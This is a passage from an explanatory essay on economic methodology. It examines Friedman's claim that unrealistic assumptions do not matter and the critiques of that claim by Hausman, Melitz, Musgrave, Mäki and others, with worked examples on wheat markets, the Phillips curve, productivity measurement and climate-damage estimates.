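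### Looking under the hood

The philosopher Daniel Hausman looked for the reasoning that made Friedman's conclusion so persuasive. In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) he reconstructs it as follows:

1. A good hypothesis gives correct predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain.
2. The only test of a hypothesis is therefore whether it gives correct predictions about those phenomena.
3. Nothing else about it, including the realism of its assumptions, is relevant to judging it.

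Hausman accepts the first statement for the sake of argument but argues that the second does not follow from it, though it sounds like a restatement. To show this, he applies the same reasoning to used cars and reaches a conclusion he considers false. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test of one is whether it drives that way, and nothing a mechanic finds under the hood can matter.

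A test drive is a small sample of how a car will perform. The buyer cares about the rest of the car's life, perhaps on worse roads, and so has reason to look under the hood. Economists likewise see how a theory performed in a few past episodes and want to rely on it in the next one, which gives them reason to examine its assumptions.

The wheat market shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the only records come from past taxes, and the model fits them perfectly. The farmers may be working out marginal cost, as the model assumes, or they may have a habit of growing a thousand bushels for every dollar they receive per bushel, without thinking about costs. A $2 tax raises the price to $7 in either case. Now suppose more expensive fertiliser adds $2 to the cost of growing each bushel. Farmers who calculate respond as they would to a tax, and the price again rises to $7. Farmers who follow the habit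 look only at the price they receive, so they still grow six thousand bushels each and the price stays at $6. Economists could not have used the tax records to tell the two kinds of farmer apart, but they might have learned the difference by asking a few farmers how they decide how much to grow.

Friedman's defenders can reasonably reply that a mechanic learns something from a worn belt only because cars with worn belts have broken down before, so the inspection itself uses predictive evidence. Hausman agrees, but denies that this rescues Friedman. The evidence that makes the inspection useful comes from a wide range of predictions, including many that don't interest the buyer in themselves, whereas Friedman had told economists to judge a theory by a narrow range. (Stiglitz later demanded that economists test all of a model's predictions.) Friedman's remarks on indirect tests do give the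 wider evidence some weight. But according to archival work by Daniel Hammond that Hausman cites, those remarks were missing from his first draft and echo George Stigler and Arthur Burns's criticisms of it.

Hausman thinks economists can accept some theories with false assumptions. The theory of grain markets assumes that wheat can be divided infinitely finely, but this error hardly matters, just as a car's broken air-conditioner hardly matters in Alaska. A long record of good performance also makes inspection less necessary, as with a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. But an econometric study, a statistical test of an economic theory, is harder to interpret than a test drive. Friedman argued that people mistakenly look at assumptions because theories are hard to test, whereas Hausman thinks this difficulty is a reason to look at them.

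Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* describes how Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer drew on Friedman in 2008 to argue that neuroscience cannot refute economic models, because the models assume nothing about the physiology of the brain. This position is safer than Friedman's, since a model that makes no claims about the brain cannot be wrong about it. But it does not answer Hausman, because a study of the brain could still help an economist foresee when a familiar pattern of choices will stop.

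### When the conditions of a test are false

Hausman assumes that economists can tell whether a theory has passed its tests. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, shows that false assumptions can also make test results harder to interpret. He distinguishes generative assumptions from auxiliary ones. Economists derive a hypothesis from generative assumptions, and profit maximisation is usually one of these. They add auxiliary assumptions to the hypothesis to get a prediction from it. Auxiliary assumptions usually state that the conditions for the test hold, and the most common is "other things being equal". The same statement can be either kind, depending on the test.

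An economist might test the hypothesis that wheat farms expand until marginal cost equals price by checking the records of an old tax, expecting to find that the price rose by a dollar. That expectation also depends on the auxiliary assumption that demand stayed the same. Melitz argues that any evidence against this assumption weakens the test, whether or not the price rose by a dollar.

In an example with invented numbers, the economist initially gives the hypothesis a 50 per cent probability. If it is true and demand did not move, the price is certain to rise by exactly a dollar. Otherwise, there is a 20 per cent chance that the price rises by a dollar. If the economist is sure that demand did not move, a dollar increase raises the probability of the hypothesis to 83 per cent, and any other result refutes it. If there is an even chance that demand moved, a dollar increase raises the probability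 only to 75 per cent, and any other result lowers it only to 33 per cent.

Melitz applies this reasoning to the ball and the feather. Friedman treats the ball's on-time landing as support for the law of falling bodies, but attributes the feather's late landing to air resistance. If failed predictions could always be explained this way, none could count against a hypothesis. Melitz suggests that readers accept Friedman's explanation because they already know that balls drop and feathers float. If the objects were an unknown *x* and *y*, readers could not tell from the timings alone whether the law was wrong or the conditions were wrong for applying it.

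Friedman could answer that physicists timed many objects, not just two, and so learned how large the law's errors are in different circumstances. He counted this knowledge as part of the hypothesis. This fairly describes how a science finds the limits of a law. But to learn from the feather, the physicists had to know that it was falling through air, so the truth of an assumption did affect how they interpreted the test.

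Melitz argues that false generative assumptions do less harm. They don't interfere with a test, and a true hypothesis can follow from a false premise. For example, "all animals can fly" implies that winged animals can, which is mostly right. But false generative assumptions do reduce confidence in cases that nobody has tested. A hypothesis derived from well-supported premises gains some support from them, which it loses if the premises turn out to be false. Melitz thus reaches Hausman's conclusion through an argument about probability.

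Melitz is also sceptical of Friedman's suggestion that economists can safely ignore a theory's unintended implications. If economists could say exactly which implications they did not mean, they could stop asserting them. Melitz asks for a single rule stating when producers are not expected to maximise profits, and finds none in the essay. The economist Christopher Archibald had made a similar complaint about the cigarette example. Friedman replied sharply in 1963 that he had meant the example to show why economists need such rules, not that they already had them. The philosopher Alan Musgrave later made some progress on the problem by distinguishing the claims that an unrealistic assumption can express.

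### Selection without maximisers

Friedman's argument from natural selection seemed to offer a way around these difficulties. If competition removes firms that fail to maximise profits, economists have a reason to expect maximising behaviour even in markets they have not studied. Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that anyone who believes in profit maximisation for this reason should build the theory on selection: "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" that it leads to in certain circumstances (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). A theory of selection would show when competition produces maximisers, whereas an economist who simply assumes maximisation has no way to find out.

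Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* had already started from selection in 1950. He says his approach "dispenses with" profit maximisation and treats the economy as a mechanism that selects among firms' exploratory actions. Sidney Winter, partly with Richard Nelson, later modelled the process in detail, with firms that follow rules of thumb and grow by reinvesting their earnings. One problem Nelson and Winter noticed is that the most profitable rule in one state of the market may not be the most profitable in another.

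The wheat farms can illustrate this. Some farmers grow four thousand bushels every year out of habit, and others grow eight thousand. What a farm has left after its growing costs depends on the price:

| Price per bushel | Farm growing 4,000 | Farm growing 8,000 | Farm that maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,500 |
| $6 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $18,000 |
| $7 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $24,500 |

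At $7 the large farms do better than the small ones and buy up land. More wheat then comes to market, the price falls below $6, and the small farms have the advantage. The two habits could therefore coexist indefinitely. A farmer who maximised would beat both at all three prices, but selection works only on the farmers who exist, and perhaps none of them maximises.

Blume and Easley asked what happens when maximisers are present. In their first model, each firm has one owner, nobody can borrow or lend, and firms pay for their inputs out of past earnings. Friedman's claim largely holds in this model. If two owners are equally patient and returns do not increase with scale, a firm that maximises and consistently earns a higher return drives out one that does not.

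The condition about patience matters because survival depends on the return multiplied by the weight the owner gives to next year's income. Suppose one firm maximises and turns each dollar into $1.10, but its owner values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A rival turns each dollar into $1.06, and its owner values next year's dollar at 95 cents. The products are 0.99 and 1.007. If that gap persists, the maximising firm shrinks because its owner keeps spending the profits.

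Even when only maximisers survive, the economy may never settle at the competitive equilibrium that economists usually derive from profit maximisation. Firms' earnings change their output, output changes prices, and prices change which firms earn most. Blume and Easley construct examples in which this process continues forever, in cycles or chaotic patterns.

Letting firms raise money from investors does not help selection eliminate firms that fail to maximise. If all the investors judge firms correctly, they never fund such firms, so there are none to eliminate. If they disagree, investors with mistaken beliefs can grow richer over time and keep badly run firms in business.

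Friedman said only that selection "helps to validate" his hypothesis, and the model without borrowing supports that limited claim. But Blume and Easley had to state conditions about owners' patience, sources of finance and investors' beliefs, and these are themselves assumptions about real firms. An economist has to check whether these conditions hold in a particular industry to know whether selection justifies the as-if claim there.

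### Boland's defence

Lawrence Boland argued in 1979 that most criticisms of Friedman's essay failed. He read the essay as a work of instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true, and later called it an instrumentalist argument for instrumentalism "and nothing more". An instrumentalist already accepts that an assumption can be false and that a true prediction cannot prove the assumption behind it. Neither point refutes someone who wants only successful predictions and has them. Boland therefore found the essay consistent and thought that a critic would have to refute instrumentalism itself.

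Boland reports that Friedman called the 1979 article "entirely correct". His approval does not settle what he meant in 1953, and scholars still disagree. Mäki has reinterpreted the essay as realist, meaning that it takes theories to aim at truth. *Critical reflections on a realist interpretation of Friedman's 'Methodology of Positive Economics'* replies that an instrumentalist reading fits the text without forcing it.

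Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economic thought, took up Boland's challenge in 1980. He accepted that Friedman was an instrumentalist and that a charge of inconsistency against him would fail, but he objected to Friedman's goal. He argued that scientists want explanations as well as predictions, and that if explanation is one of the aims of economics, predictive success cannot be all that matters in a theory. This criticism is better than most because it identifies the premise Friedman needs, but it will not persuade anyone who cares only about prediction. Hausman's argument is harder for such a person to dismiss, since he accepts that goal and argues that inspecting assumptions helps to reach it.

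Instrumentalism seems well suited to practical policy, since a finance minister may care only whether a measure works. Boland and William Frazer defended it on that ground in 1983, but Hoover (1984), in *Methodology*, disputed that it was sound even there. New policies are difficult to judge by prediction alone, because introducing one changes the conditions under which the theory had predicted well. In a companion comment, also titled *Methodology*, Hirsch and De Marchi (1984) doubted that Boland's label of instrumentalism fitted Friedman's work as an economist. They saw him as closer to the American philosopher John Dewey, who also judged ideas by their practical results but put more weight on careful observation. They noted that Friedman collected facts at great length and, when he found a regularity that worked, wanted to explain it.

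### Friedman and the Phillips curve

Friedman did not trust the most famous regularity he tried to explain, the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that wages in Britain had risen faster when unemployment was low. Samuelson and Robert Solow adapted the idea to American prices in 1960 and described their curve as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability. On the usual account, many economists of the 1960s concluded that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted more inflation. The historian James Forder disputes that account, which probably exaggerates how naive Friedman's opponents were.

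Friedman attacked the idea in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. Suppose that prices have been stable and the government expands the money supply. Spending rises, firms want more workers, and wages go up by 3 per cent while prices go up by 5. Labour is 2 per cent cheaper for employers in real terms, so they hire. But workers still judge their pay by the old prices, so they see a rise of 3 per cent and accept the jobs, and unemployment falls. In time workers notice that prices have risen and demand higher wages to make up for it, and unemployment returns to where it was.

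Economists now usually write the argument as an equation. With convenient numbers it is

inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment),

with everything in per cent. When people expect no inflation, a government can reduce unemployment from 5 per cent to 3 by accepting inflation of 2 per cent. If they expect 2 per cent the following year, the same policy takes 4 per cent inflation, and then 6 the year after. If the government holds inflation at 2 per cent instead, unemployment goes back to 5. The supposedly stable Phillips curve is this equation with expected inflation fixed at zero, so anyone who relied on it as a permanent menu was assuming that workers never learn.

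Picchio argues that Friedman could not have attacked the Phillips curve's assumption about expectations if he had followed his own 1953 essay. The curve was still predicting inflation and unemployment well when he criticized it, and the essay's standard was to judge it by those predictions, not by how well it described workers' beliefs about their wages. Picchio imagines a Keynesian who has read the essay replying that the curve may well assume, falsely, that expectations do not adjust, but that the assumption works for the curve's purpose.

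The next decade went largely as Friedman had warned. Annual averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show that unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent between 1961 and 1969 while inflation rose from about 1 per cent to 5.5, consistent with the simple curve. Between 1973 and 1975, however, both rose, unemployment from 4.9 to 8.5 per cent and inflation from 6.2 to 9.1. Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, quoted by Picchio, call Friedman's forecast "one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist".

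Melitz's argument is a reason for some caution about this verdict. Other things were not equal in those years, because oil-exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price of crude in the winter of 1973–74, which by itself would tend to raise both prices and unemployment. The figures are strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but weaker evidence that it broke down because of workers' expectations.

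A defender of Friedman can say that the address did follow the essay's method. Friedman proposed a rival hypothesis whose predictions about inflation and unemployment differed from those of the Phillips curve, and events fit his predictions better. The essay allows economists to take their hypotheses from anywhere, including common sense about workers. Picchio accepts that Friedman's hypothesis would eventually have proved better by Friedman's own standard. But Friedman thought the first effects of higher inflation would take two to five years to wear off, and he told governments what to do without waiting for the results.

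A defender of Friedman can reply that his essay also permits judgements on incomplete evidence and allows assumptions to serve as an indirect test of a theory. Picchio's imaginary Keynesian objects that indirect evidence can support a theory but never discredit one. Friedman's essay does not impose this limit, because an assumption that he treats as an implication can turn out to be false, which would count against the theory.

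This defence succeeds, but it makes Friedman's dismissal of the pricing surveys even harder to justify. It also conflicts with his warning in the essay that economists make a mistake when they use assumptions to "determine the circumstances for which a theory holds". In 1967 he used an assumption this way himself, and correctly worked out where the Phillips curve would stop holding.

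## Which false assumptions are harmless?

Whether a false assumption is harmless depends on how and where someone uses it. The Phillips curve, for example, assumed that workers never come to expect inflation. This did little harm while prices were nearly stable, but it ruined the curve once they were not. From the 1960s onwards, philosophers tried to sort assumptions by their role, so that economists could test each kind appropriately.

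The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel began to answer this question in 1963 by distinguishing three senses in which Friedman's essay had used "unrealistic". Caamaño Alegre (2020) lists them in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* as abstraction, falsity and idealisation. An economist who describes the wheat market without mentioning the weather is abstracting from it. One who claims that farms pay no rent is saying something false. One who says that a single farm has no effect on the price is describing an ideal case, which real farms approach as they get smaller.

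The dispute is about assumptions that describe ideal cases, since nobody objects to abstraction or defends plain error. Physicists can correct such assumptions step by step, as they do for the falling ball. Caamaño Alegre argues that Friedman's own test gives economists a reason to do the same, because putting back the factors they left out improves their predictions. But an economist can know that an assumption describes an ideal case without knowing whether it is safe to use today.

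### Three readings of one sentence

The philosopher Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, came closer to an answer by asking what an economist claims when making an assumption. His example, "assume that the government's budget is balanced", can express three different claims.

A small model makes the differences visible. National income is the sum of what households, firms and the government spend. Firms invest $100 billion, the government spends $200 billion and collects the same amount in tax, and households spend three quarters of their income after tax. With national income *Y* in billions of dollars,

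*Y* = 0.75(*Y* − 200) + 100 + 200,

so *Y* is 600. If the government collects less tax than it spends, households have more to spend, and their spending becomes other people's income. Each dollar of deficit adds $3 to national income.

If the balanced budget is a negligibility assumption, it means that a deficit would make no detectable difference to the result. To refute it, a critic has to show that the deficit makes a detectable difference, not just that it exists. A deficit of $1 billion raises income from $600 billion to $603 billion, or by half a per cent. A deficit of $40 billion raises it to $720 billion, so the model's answer of $600 billion is too low by a sixth.

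The economist may instead mean that the model applies only where the budget balances, which is a domain assumption. A country with a large deficit would then not count against the model, because it lies outside the domain. A country with a balanced budget and an income far from the predicted one would refute it. If no government ever balanced its budget, the model could not be refuted or used. Musgrave concluded that unrealistic domain assumptions make a theory less testable and so less significant, which is the opposite of Friedman's dictum.

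On the heuristic reading, the economist assumes a balanced budget for now and intends to drop the assumption later. Suppose firms cut their investment from $100 billion to $80 billion. If the government keeps collecting $200 billion in taxes, income falls by $80 billion, to $520 billion. At the next step, the economist lets taxes equal a third of income, which also brings in $200 billion before the slump. Tax receipts then fall with income, the government runs a deficit of about $13 billion, and income falls only to $560 billion, half the drop predicted at the first step. A heuristic assumption fails if nobody can relax it, or if relaxing it brings the model no closer to the facts.

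An assumption can also change from one kind to another. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on each other because it was too small to matter. Caamaño Alegre recounts that when astronomers' observations became more precise, the same assumption became a first step towards a theory that included those forces.

Musgrave suspected that economists make such changes under criticism without noticing. For example, a critic shows that deficits affect income, and the economist answers that the model applies only to governments with balanced budgets. The critic replies that hardly any government has one, and the economist says the assumption was only a first approximation. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the economist began by claiming that the model worked for every country and ended by claiming only that it might work for some after more research.

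### Negligible, tractable and necessary

Mäki accepted most of this scheme and refined it in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth* (2000) by separating undetectable effects from negligible ones. In the budget model, a deficit of $4 billion raises income by 2 per cent. Statisticians who measure income to within 1 per cent would detect this, but a minister who only wants to know whether income has fallen by 10 per cent could ignore it.

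He adds joint negligibility, where several factors together have a negligible effect. If the country with the $4 billion deficit also imports $3 billion more than it exports, the two effects cancel and income is back at $600 billion. An economist can leave out both the deficit and foreign trade, but leaving out only one of them causes a 2 per cent error.

The general idea is to restate a false assumption as the claim the modeller means to make. Mäki develops this idea further in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*. For example, a forecaster who assumes that the economy has no foreign trade, which is false of almost every country, may mean that foreign trade has too little effect on inflation to matter for this forecast. That claim may be true, and it is the one critics should examine. Its truth depends partly on the economy and partly on what the forecaster and the audience need,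 so it can be true for one forecast and false for another.

This makes criticism fairer but also easier to evade, because someone who restates an assumption only after a critic has attacked it can usually find a version that is true. Mäki answers that a model needs a commentary stating its purpose and audience, since equations cannot specify how they relate to the world. He also admits one exception to the scheme. An economist who makes a heuristic assumption, which Mäki calls an "early-step" assumption, does not yet claim anything about the economy that would have to be true, so here Mäki allows that Friedman was right about false assumptions.

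Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, added a fourth kind, the tractability assumption, which economists make because they cannot solve a problem without it. His main example is Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth, the output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. The method multiplies the growth of each input by that input's share of costs, then subtracts the results from the growth of output. But calculating these shares requires the marginal cost of production and the price of capital, and statistical agencies normally record neither.

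Solow got around this with two assumptions. Under perfect competition price equals marginal cost, so labour's share of costs is the same as its share of income, which is on record. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, the cost shares add up to one, so capital's share is whatever labour's is not. This gives

productivity growth = output growth − *s* × labour growth − (1 − *s*) × capital growth,

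where *s* is labour's share of income. If *s* is 60 per cent and output grows by 4 per cent, labour by 3 and capital by 1, productivity has grown by 1.8 per cent.

But suppose firms charge 20 per cent more than marginal cost. Labour's share of costs is then 72 per cent, and productivity has really grown by only about 1.6 per cent. Solow's formula overstates productivity growth whenever labour grows faster than capital, as it tends to in a boom, and understates it when firms lay people off. Measured productivity would therefore rise and fall with the business cycle even if true productivity growth were steady.

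American productivity figures moved with the business cycle, and in the 1980s Robert Hall argued that imperfect competition was at least part of the reason. To drop Solow's assumption of perfect competition, he had to assume that productivity grew at a constant rate, apart from random deviations. In 1995 Werner Roeger dropped that assumption too. He took a second measure of productivity growth, based on prices, and subtracted it from Solow's, so that true productivity growth cancelled out. The two measures should have agreed under perfect competition, and firms' mark-ups explained more than 90 per cent of the difference between them.

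Hindriks sees this sequence as progress, and as evidence that economists care about the truth of their assumptions. It also shows that an assumption can be indispensable without being harmless. Solow could not have calculated anything without assuming perfect competition, but the assumption gave a misleading picture of booms and recessions. Economists' mathematics and data may require an assumption, but that is no reason to think the error is small.

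### Gravity, vacuums and profit

Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by comparing it to the assumption that a ball falls in a vacuum. Mäki argues that this is the wrong comparison, because the two assumptions do different work:

| | Cause under study | Other causes, set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Falling ball | The Earth's gravity | Air pressure, wind, magnetism |
| Firm | The desire for profit | Fairness, security, reputation, market share |

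A physicist who assumes a vacuum ignores air resistance in order to study gravity alone. The assumption is badly wrong for a feather drifting to the ground, but gravity still pulls the feather down. The equivalent assumption in economics is that firms have no motives other than profit. Profit maximisation, however, is the force the economist is studying, so assuming it is like assuming that the Earth attracts falling bodies. If firms did not seek profit at all, the theory of the firm would be like a theory of falling bodies in a world without gravity.

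The pricing surveys contain evidence of both harmless and more serious false assumptions. The businessmen who told Hall and Hitch that full cost was the "right" price had a motive besides profit, but a theory of profit-seeking can hold despite that, just as the theory of gravity holds despite air resistance. Lester's firms are a more serious problem because they looked for savings only after wages had risen, so they had apparently been neglecting profits. Mäki notes that his comparison treats profit maximisation as a motive. Friedman often meant only that firms end up maximising profits, which natural selection could bring about whatever managers want.

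Mäki finds a similar confusion in Friedman's example of the wheat traders' eyes. Critics had objected to the false assumption that businessmen maximise profits, and Friedman replied that it would be absurd to leave nothing out. Friedman (1953) conceded that a completely realistic theory was "in part a straw man", since his critics wanted only more realistic assumptions, but he thought that testing a theory's predictions was an adequate response to this milder demand too.

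As-if claims differ in a similar way. A physicist who says that a ball falls as if gravity were the only force acting on it is describing a real force and imagining only that the others are absent. When Friedman says that leaves grow as if they were seeking sunlight, the seeking itself is imaginary. Mäki considers the first kind of claim compatible with realism, but thinks the second encourages people to treat theories as useful fictions.

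Whether a claim of the first kind is acceptable depends on how strong the neglected forces are, as with any negligibility assumption. A claim of the second kind is safe only while something makes the real cause produce the same effects as the imaginary one would, as survival does for leaves. The claim that firms act "as if they maximised profit" can be of either kind. It is of the first kind if managers want profit among other things, and of the second if they follow habits and competition eliminates the bad ones.

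Claims of the second kind also occur outside economics, and they are not always harmful. Hoyningen-Huene gives the example of the liquid-drop model, in which physicists treat an atomic nucleus as a continuous liquid with surface tension, although it consists of separate particles. Physicists accepted the model because its predictions were good enough for their purpose and they had nothing better, and it helped them build the first atomic bombs.

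### Friedman and Max Weber

Mäki's realist interpretation of Friedman's essay relies on as-if claims of the first kind, and he openly sets aside the passage about leaves. The instrumentalist interpretation, which Picchio traces to Nagel's 1963 comments, gives much more weight to that passage and to the billiard player. Hoyningen-Huene thinks that neither interpretation explains why Friedman praised unrealistic assumptions. An instrumentalist should not care whether assumptions are realistic, and a realist may tolerate false ones but would hardly recommend them.

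He suggests that Friedman was thinking of what the German sociologist Max Weber called ideal types. To form an ideal type, a scholar exaggerates some features of a phenomenon to make a pure case that exists nowhere. Weber distinguished three pure types of legitimate authority, based on law, tradition and a leader's charisma, and held that every real government mixes them. Friedman used the term "ideal type" several times in the essay without citing Weber. In the mid-1930s, Friedman had attended a seminar on Weber given by Frank Knight, an economist at Chicago.

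Friedman's two ideal types are the perfect competitor and the monopolist. Hoyningen-Huene represents a real firm as a sum,

real firm = *α* × perfect competitor + *β* × monopolist.

In Friedman's cigarette example, an economist can set *α* to 1 and *β* to 0 to study the peacetime tax, but the same values will give the wrong wartime output. On this reading, a significant theory has unrealistic assumptions because a pure case useful for analysing many firms will not describe any one of them accurately.

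The formula helps illustrate what Friedman meant, but economists could not calculate much with it. Two rival sellers may fight a price war one year and quietly cooperate the next, and no fixed mixture of competition and monopoly predicts when they will switch. The formula also doesn't supply the values of *α* and *β*, so the economist still has to judge which pure case suits the problem.

In *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53. A Weberian reading*, Galbács (2019) starts from the same comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion. Weber's ideal types help to explain behaviour because they exaggerate something people really do, such as calculating their advantage. Galbács counts Friedman as an instrumentalist because Friedman let economists replace people's real properties with as-if assumptions. Galbács also doubts that Weber influenced Friedman directly, since another member of the seminar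 recalled that Friedman lost interest and attended only occasionally.

Each reading fits some passages, because the essay contains both kinds of as-if claim. The difference between them matters most when economists apply a theory in new conditions. They can expect a real cause that the theory exaggerates to keep operating, though other causes may now outweigh it, but they have no basis for expecting the same of an invented cause.

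### The damage from climate change

Economists who estimate the cost of global warming have to apply their theories to conditions that no modern economy has experienced. William Nordhaus, who later received a Nobel prize for his work on climate, published the first numerical estimate in 1991. In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), the economist Steve Keen, the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and four others attacked his method and its successors. They recount that Nordhaus began by dividing American national output according to how sensitive each sector was to the climate. About 3 per cent came from highly sensitive sectors such as farming and forestry, and 10 per cent from moderately sensitive ones. The other 87 per cent came from sectors "that are negligibly affected by climate change".

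The last group included manufacturing and mining (26 per cent of the economy), trade and other services (28 per cent), government (14 per cent) and finance (11 per cent). Nordhaus cited heart surgery and microchip production, which take place in carefully controlled environments. He estimated that the effects he could quantify from 3°C of warming would cost the United States about a quarter of 1 per cent of national income. He raised the figure to around 1 per cent of world income to allow for what he had not measured, called this adjustment "purely ad hoc", and guessed that the total was unlikely to exceed 2 per cent.

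According to Keen and colleagues, 11 of the 18 studies behind the damage estimates in the 2014 report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) added up losses by sector in this way. They object that wildfires and floods damage factories as well as fields, that people cannot work in places too hot to live in, and that manufacturers need food, energy and raw materials from outside. They suggest that referees who had learned their method from Friedman treated the 87 per cent assumption as a harmless simplification. They argue that it was what Musgrave calls a domain assumption, so if it is false, the conclusions are false too.

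They are right to challenge the assumption, but they have probably misclassified it. Nordhaus wrote that the effect on these sectors was negligible, which is a negligibility assumption, and a false assumption of that kind also leads to false conclusions. A loss that is trivial for a manufacturer can still be large compared with the number the economist is trying to estimate. If the "negligible" sectors lost only 1 per cent of their output, this would add 0.87 percentage points to the damage, more than three times the original estimate of a quarter of a point. To change that estimate by less than a tenth, they would have to lose less than 30 cents in every $1,000 of output.

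Nordhaus's defenders can point out that he was writing about direct effects over the next 50 to 75 years, and that he allowed for the rest by raising his estimate to 1 per cent. That leaves room for an average loss of almost 0.9 per cent in the sectors he had set aside. This is a fair defence of his caution, but the allowance was a guess, so it doesn't show that the assumption was harmless. Defenders also stress that people adapt. When economists let prices and production adjust in their models, the total loss is generally smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

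A second group of studies, which did not need the list of sectors, used income differences between warm and cool places today to predict the effects of warming. Richard Tol, a lead author of the IPCC's economics chapter, observed that Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich although their temperatures differ by more than 10°C, and concluded that climate is not a primary driver of income. Keen and colleagues answer that Alaska can buy grain from Iowa, while the Earth as a whole has nobody to trade with. These studies still rest on a domain assumption, that a relation between places in a stable climate also holds over time in a changing one.

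Nordhaus's later model, DICE, contains another. In its 2018 version, the percentage of world output lost to warming of *T* degrees is

0.227 × *T*²,

which is about 2 per cent at 3°C and 8 per cent at 6°C. The curve is smooth, so it can apply only if warming does not set off an abrupt change such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Nordhaus wrote that leaving out such tipping points was consistent with a survey that Lenton and others had published in 2008. Lenton and his co-authors reply that the survey warned of several that the world could reach within this century.

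More recent studies follow countries over time. Marshall Burke and colleagues related national output to temperature between 1960 and 2010, and in 2015 predicted that unmitigated warming would reduce average world income by about 23 per cent by 2100. Keen and colleagues say that the newer studies still count only activities exposed to the weather. That reasonably describes one American study they cite, which adds up separate effects on crops, deaths, electricity use and so on, but not Burke's, because national output includes what factories and offices produce. Their stronger objection is that Burke's team assumed future economies will respond to heat as past ones did, when the past record contains no warming on the scale the team was predicting.

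Economists have not agreed on a figure since. The 2023 version of DICE, which Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024, puts the loss at about 3 per cent of output for 3°C of warming, before any discounting of harm to later generations. In 2025 Timothy Neal and colleagues found that, under very high emissions, the projected loss by 2100 rose from about 11 per cent to about 40 when they let each country's output depend on weather elsewhere as well as its own. In a widely reported 2024 paper in *Nature*, Maximilian Kotz and colleagues predicted a 19 per cent loss of income within 26 years. They retracted it in December 2025, after other researchers showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly influenced the results.

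As of 2026, the main disagreement has shifted from indoor work to whether the effects of unusually hot years can be used to predict those of a permanently hotter world, where farmers and firms have had decades to adapt but may also face droughts and failed harvests in many countries at once.

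## What did Stiglitz mean by calling models blinders?

Nordhaus left out 87 per cent of the American economy, and his critics said he had left out the wrong thing. Stiglitz's remark about blinders concerns choices like this about what to leave out. He made it in a lecture to the European Economic Association in Glasgow in August 2010, published as *Rethinking Macroeconomics* (2011). The lecture was about why the standard models had failed in the financial crisis.

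Stiglitz says, "Models by their nature are like blinders." By omitting some parts of the economy, they make economists focus on the rest. A horse in blinders sees the road but not the traffic beside it, which helps unless danger comes from the side. He adds that economists also see the world through the frame a model provides, and that people discount information that contradicts their frame. So an economist who leaves something out of a model may overlook later evidence that it mattered.

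Saltelli makes the remark sound more approving of models than it is. In his paraphrase, the "beauty" of models is that they act as blinders and so allow us to see clearly what happens with the elements left in. Stiglitz does not mention beauty or clarity in this passage. The only benefit he names is focus, and he spends the rest of the passage on how focus goes wrong. He defends simplification afterwards, in a passage on trade-offs. He does link simplification to clarity earlier in the lecture, where he groups a family of theories together as "the Standard Model" and justifies this by saying that such simplifications "help to clarify what is at issue".

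### Equilibrium fictions

Stiglitz calls a false belief that sustains itself an "equilibrium fiction", an idea from his work with the economist Karla Hoff. In *Equilibrium Fictions*, Hoff and Stiglitz (2010) set out to explain how a belief that one race or caste is inferior can last when the groups do not differ in ability. They start from three psychological claims. People tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. They sort the evidence into categories, such as race, that they did not choose for themselves. They also perform better when they feel confident. In one experiment, low-caste boys at Indian junior high schools solved mazes as well as high-caste boys did until the experimenters announced everyone's caste, after which the low-caste boys solved fewer.

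In Hoff and Stiglitz's model, a person's chance of succeeding at a task depends on confidence, which is the share of past attempts the person remembers as successes. With invented numbers, let

chance of success = 0.3 + 0.4 × confidence.

Someone who remembers every attempt ends up with a confidence of 0.5 and succeeds half the time. Someone who forgets half of all failures succeeds at 60 out of 100 attempts and remembers only 20 of the 40 failures. The remembered record is 60 successes out of 80, or 75 per cent, and a confidence of 0.75 gives a success rate of exactly 0.6. This person overestimates their success rate by 15 percentage points, but nothing they remember contradicts the belief. If one group has learned to dwell on its failures and another forgets half of them, equally able people will succeed 50 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, and the gap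 will seem to confirm the prejudice that produced it.

In the lecture, Stiglitz extends the idea to economists. He says those who believe in perfect markets see even repeated crises as rare accidents that don't need explaining. Confidence can improve a boy's performance on a maze, but an economist's faith in markets does not obviously make them work better, so only the forgetting part of the mechanism carries over. An economist with forty years of data might set aside four crisis years as accidents and find that the model fits the other thirty-six very well. Stiglitz cites no study of how economists actually treat evidence that contradicts their beliefs, so this is a plausible conjecture, not a finding. The conjecture would apply just as well to economists who expect markets to fail.

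If the conjecture is right, it is a problem for Friedman, who relied on failed predictions to eliminate bad theories, because economists must first recognize that the predictions failed. Hoff and Stiglitz do think beliefs can change, though. They say in a longer draft (Hoff and Stiglitz 2009) that this happens when the disparity with reality becomes too large, and they add in the 2010 version that meeting people with a different frame can make someone suspect that their own is distorted.

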